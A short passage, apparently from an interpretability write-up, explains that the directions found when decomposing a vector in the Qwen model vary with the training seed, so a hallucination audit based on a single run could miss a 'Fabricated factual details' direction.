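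The directions listed depend partly on the random seed used in training. In another experiment, Hiramatsu and colleagues decomposed a vector that separates biomedical research questions from general instructions. Training again with a different seed gave broadly similar directions, but at Qwen's layer 20 the second run also produced one labelled "Fabricated factual details". An audit for hallucination that relied on the first run, which produced no such direction, would have missed this part of the vector.
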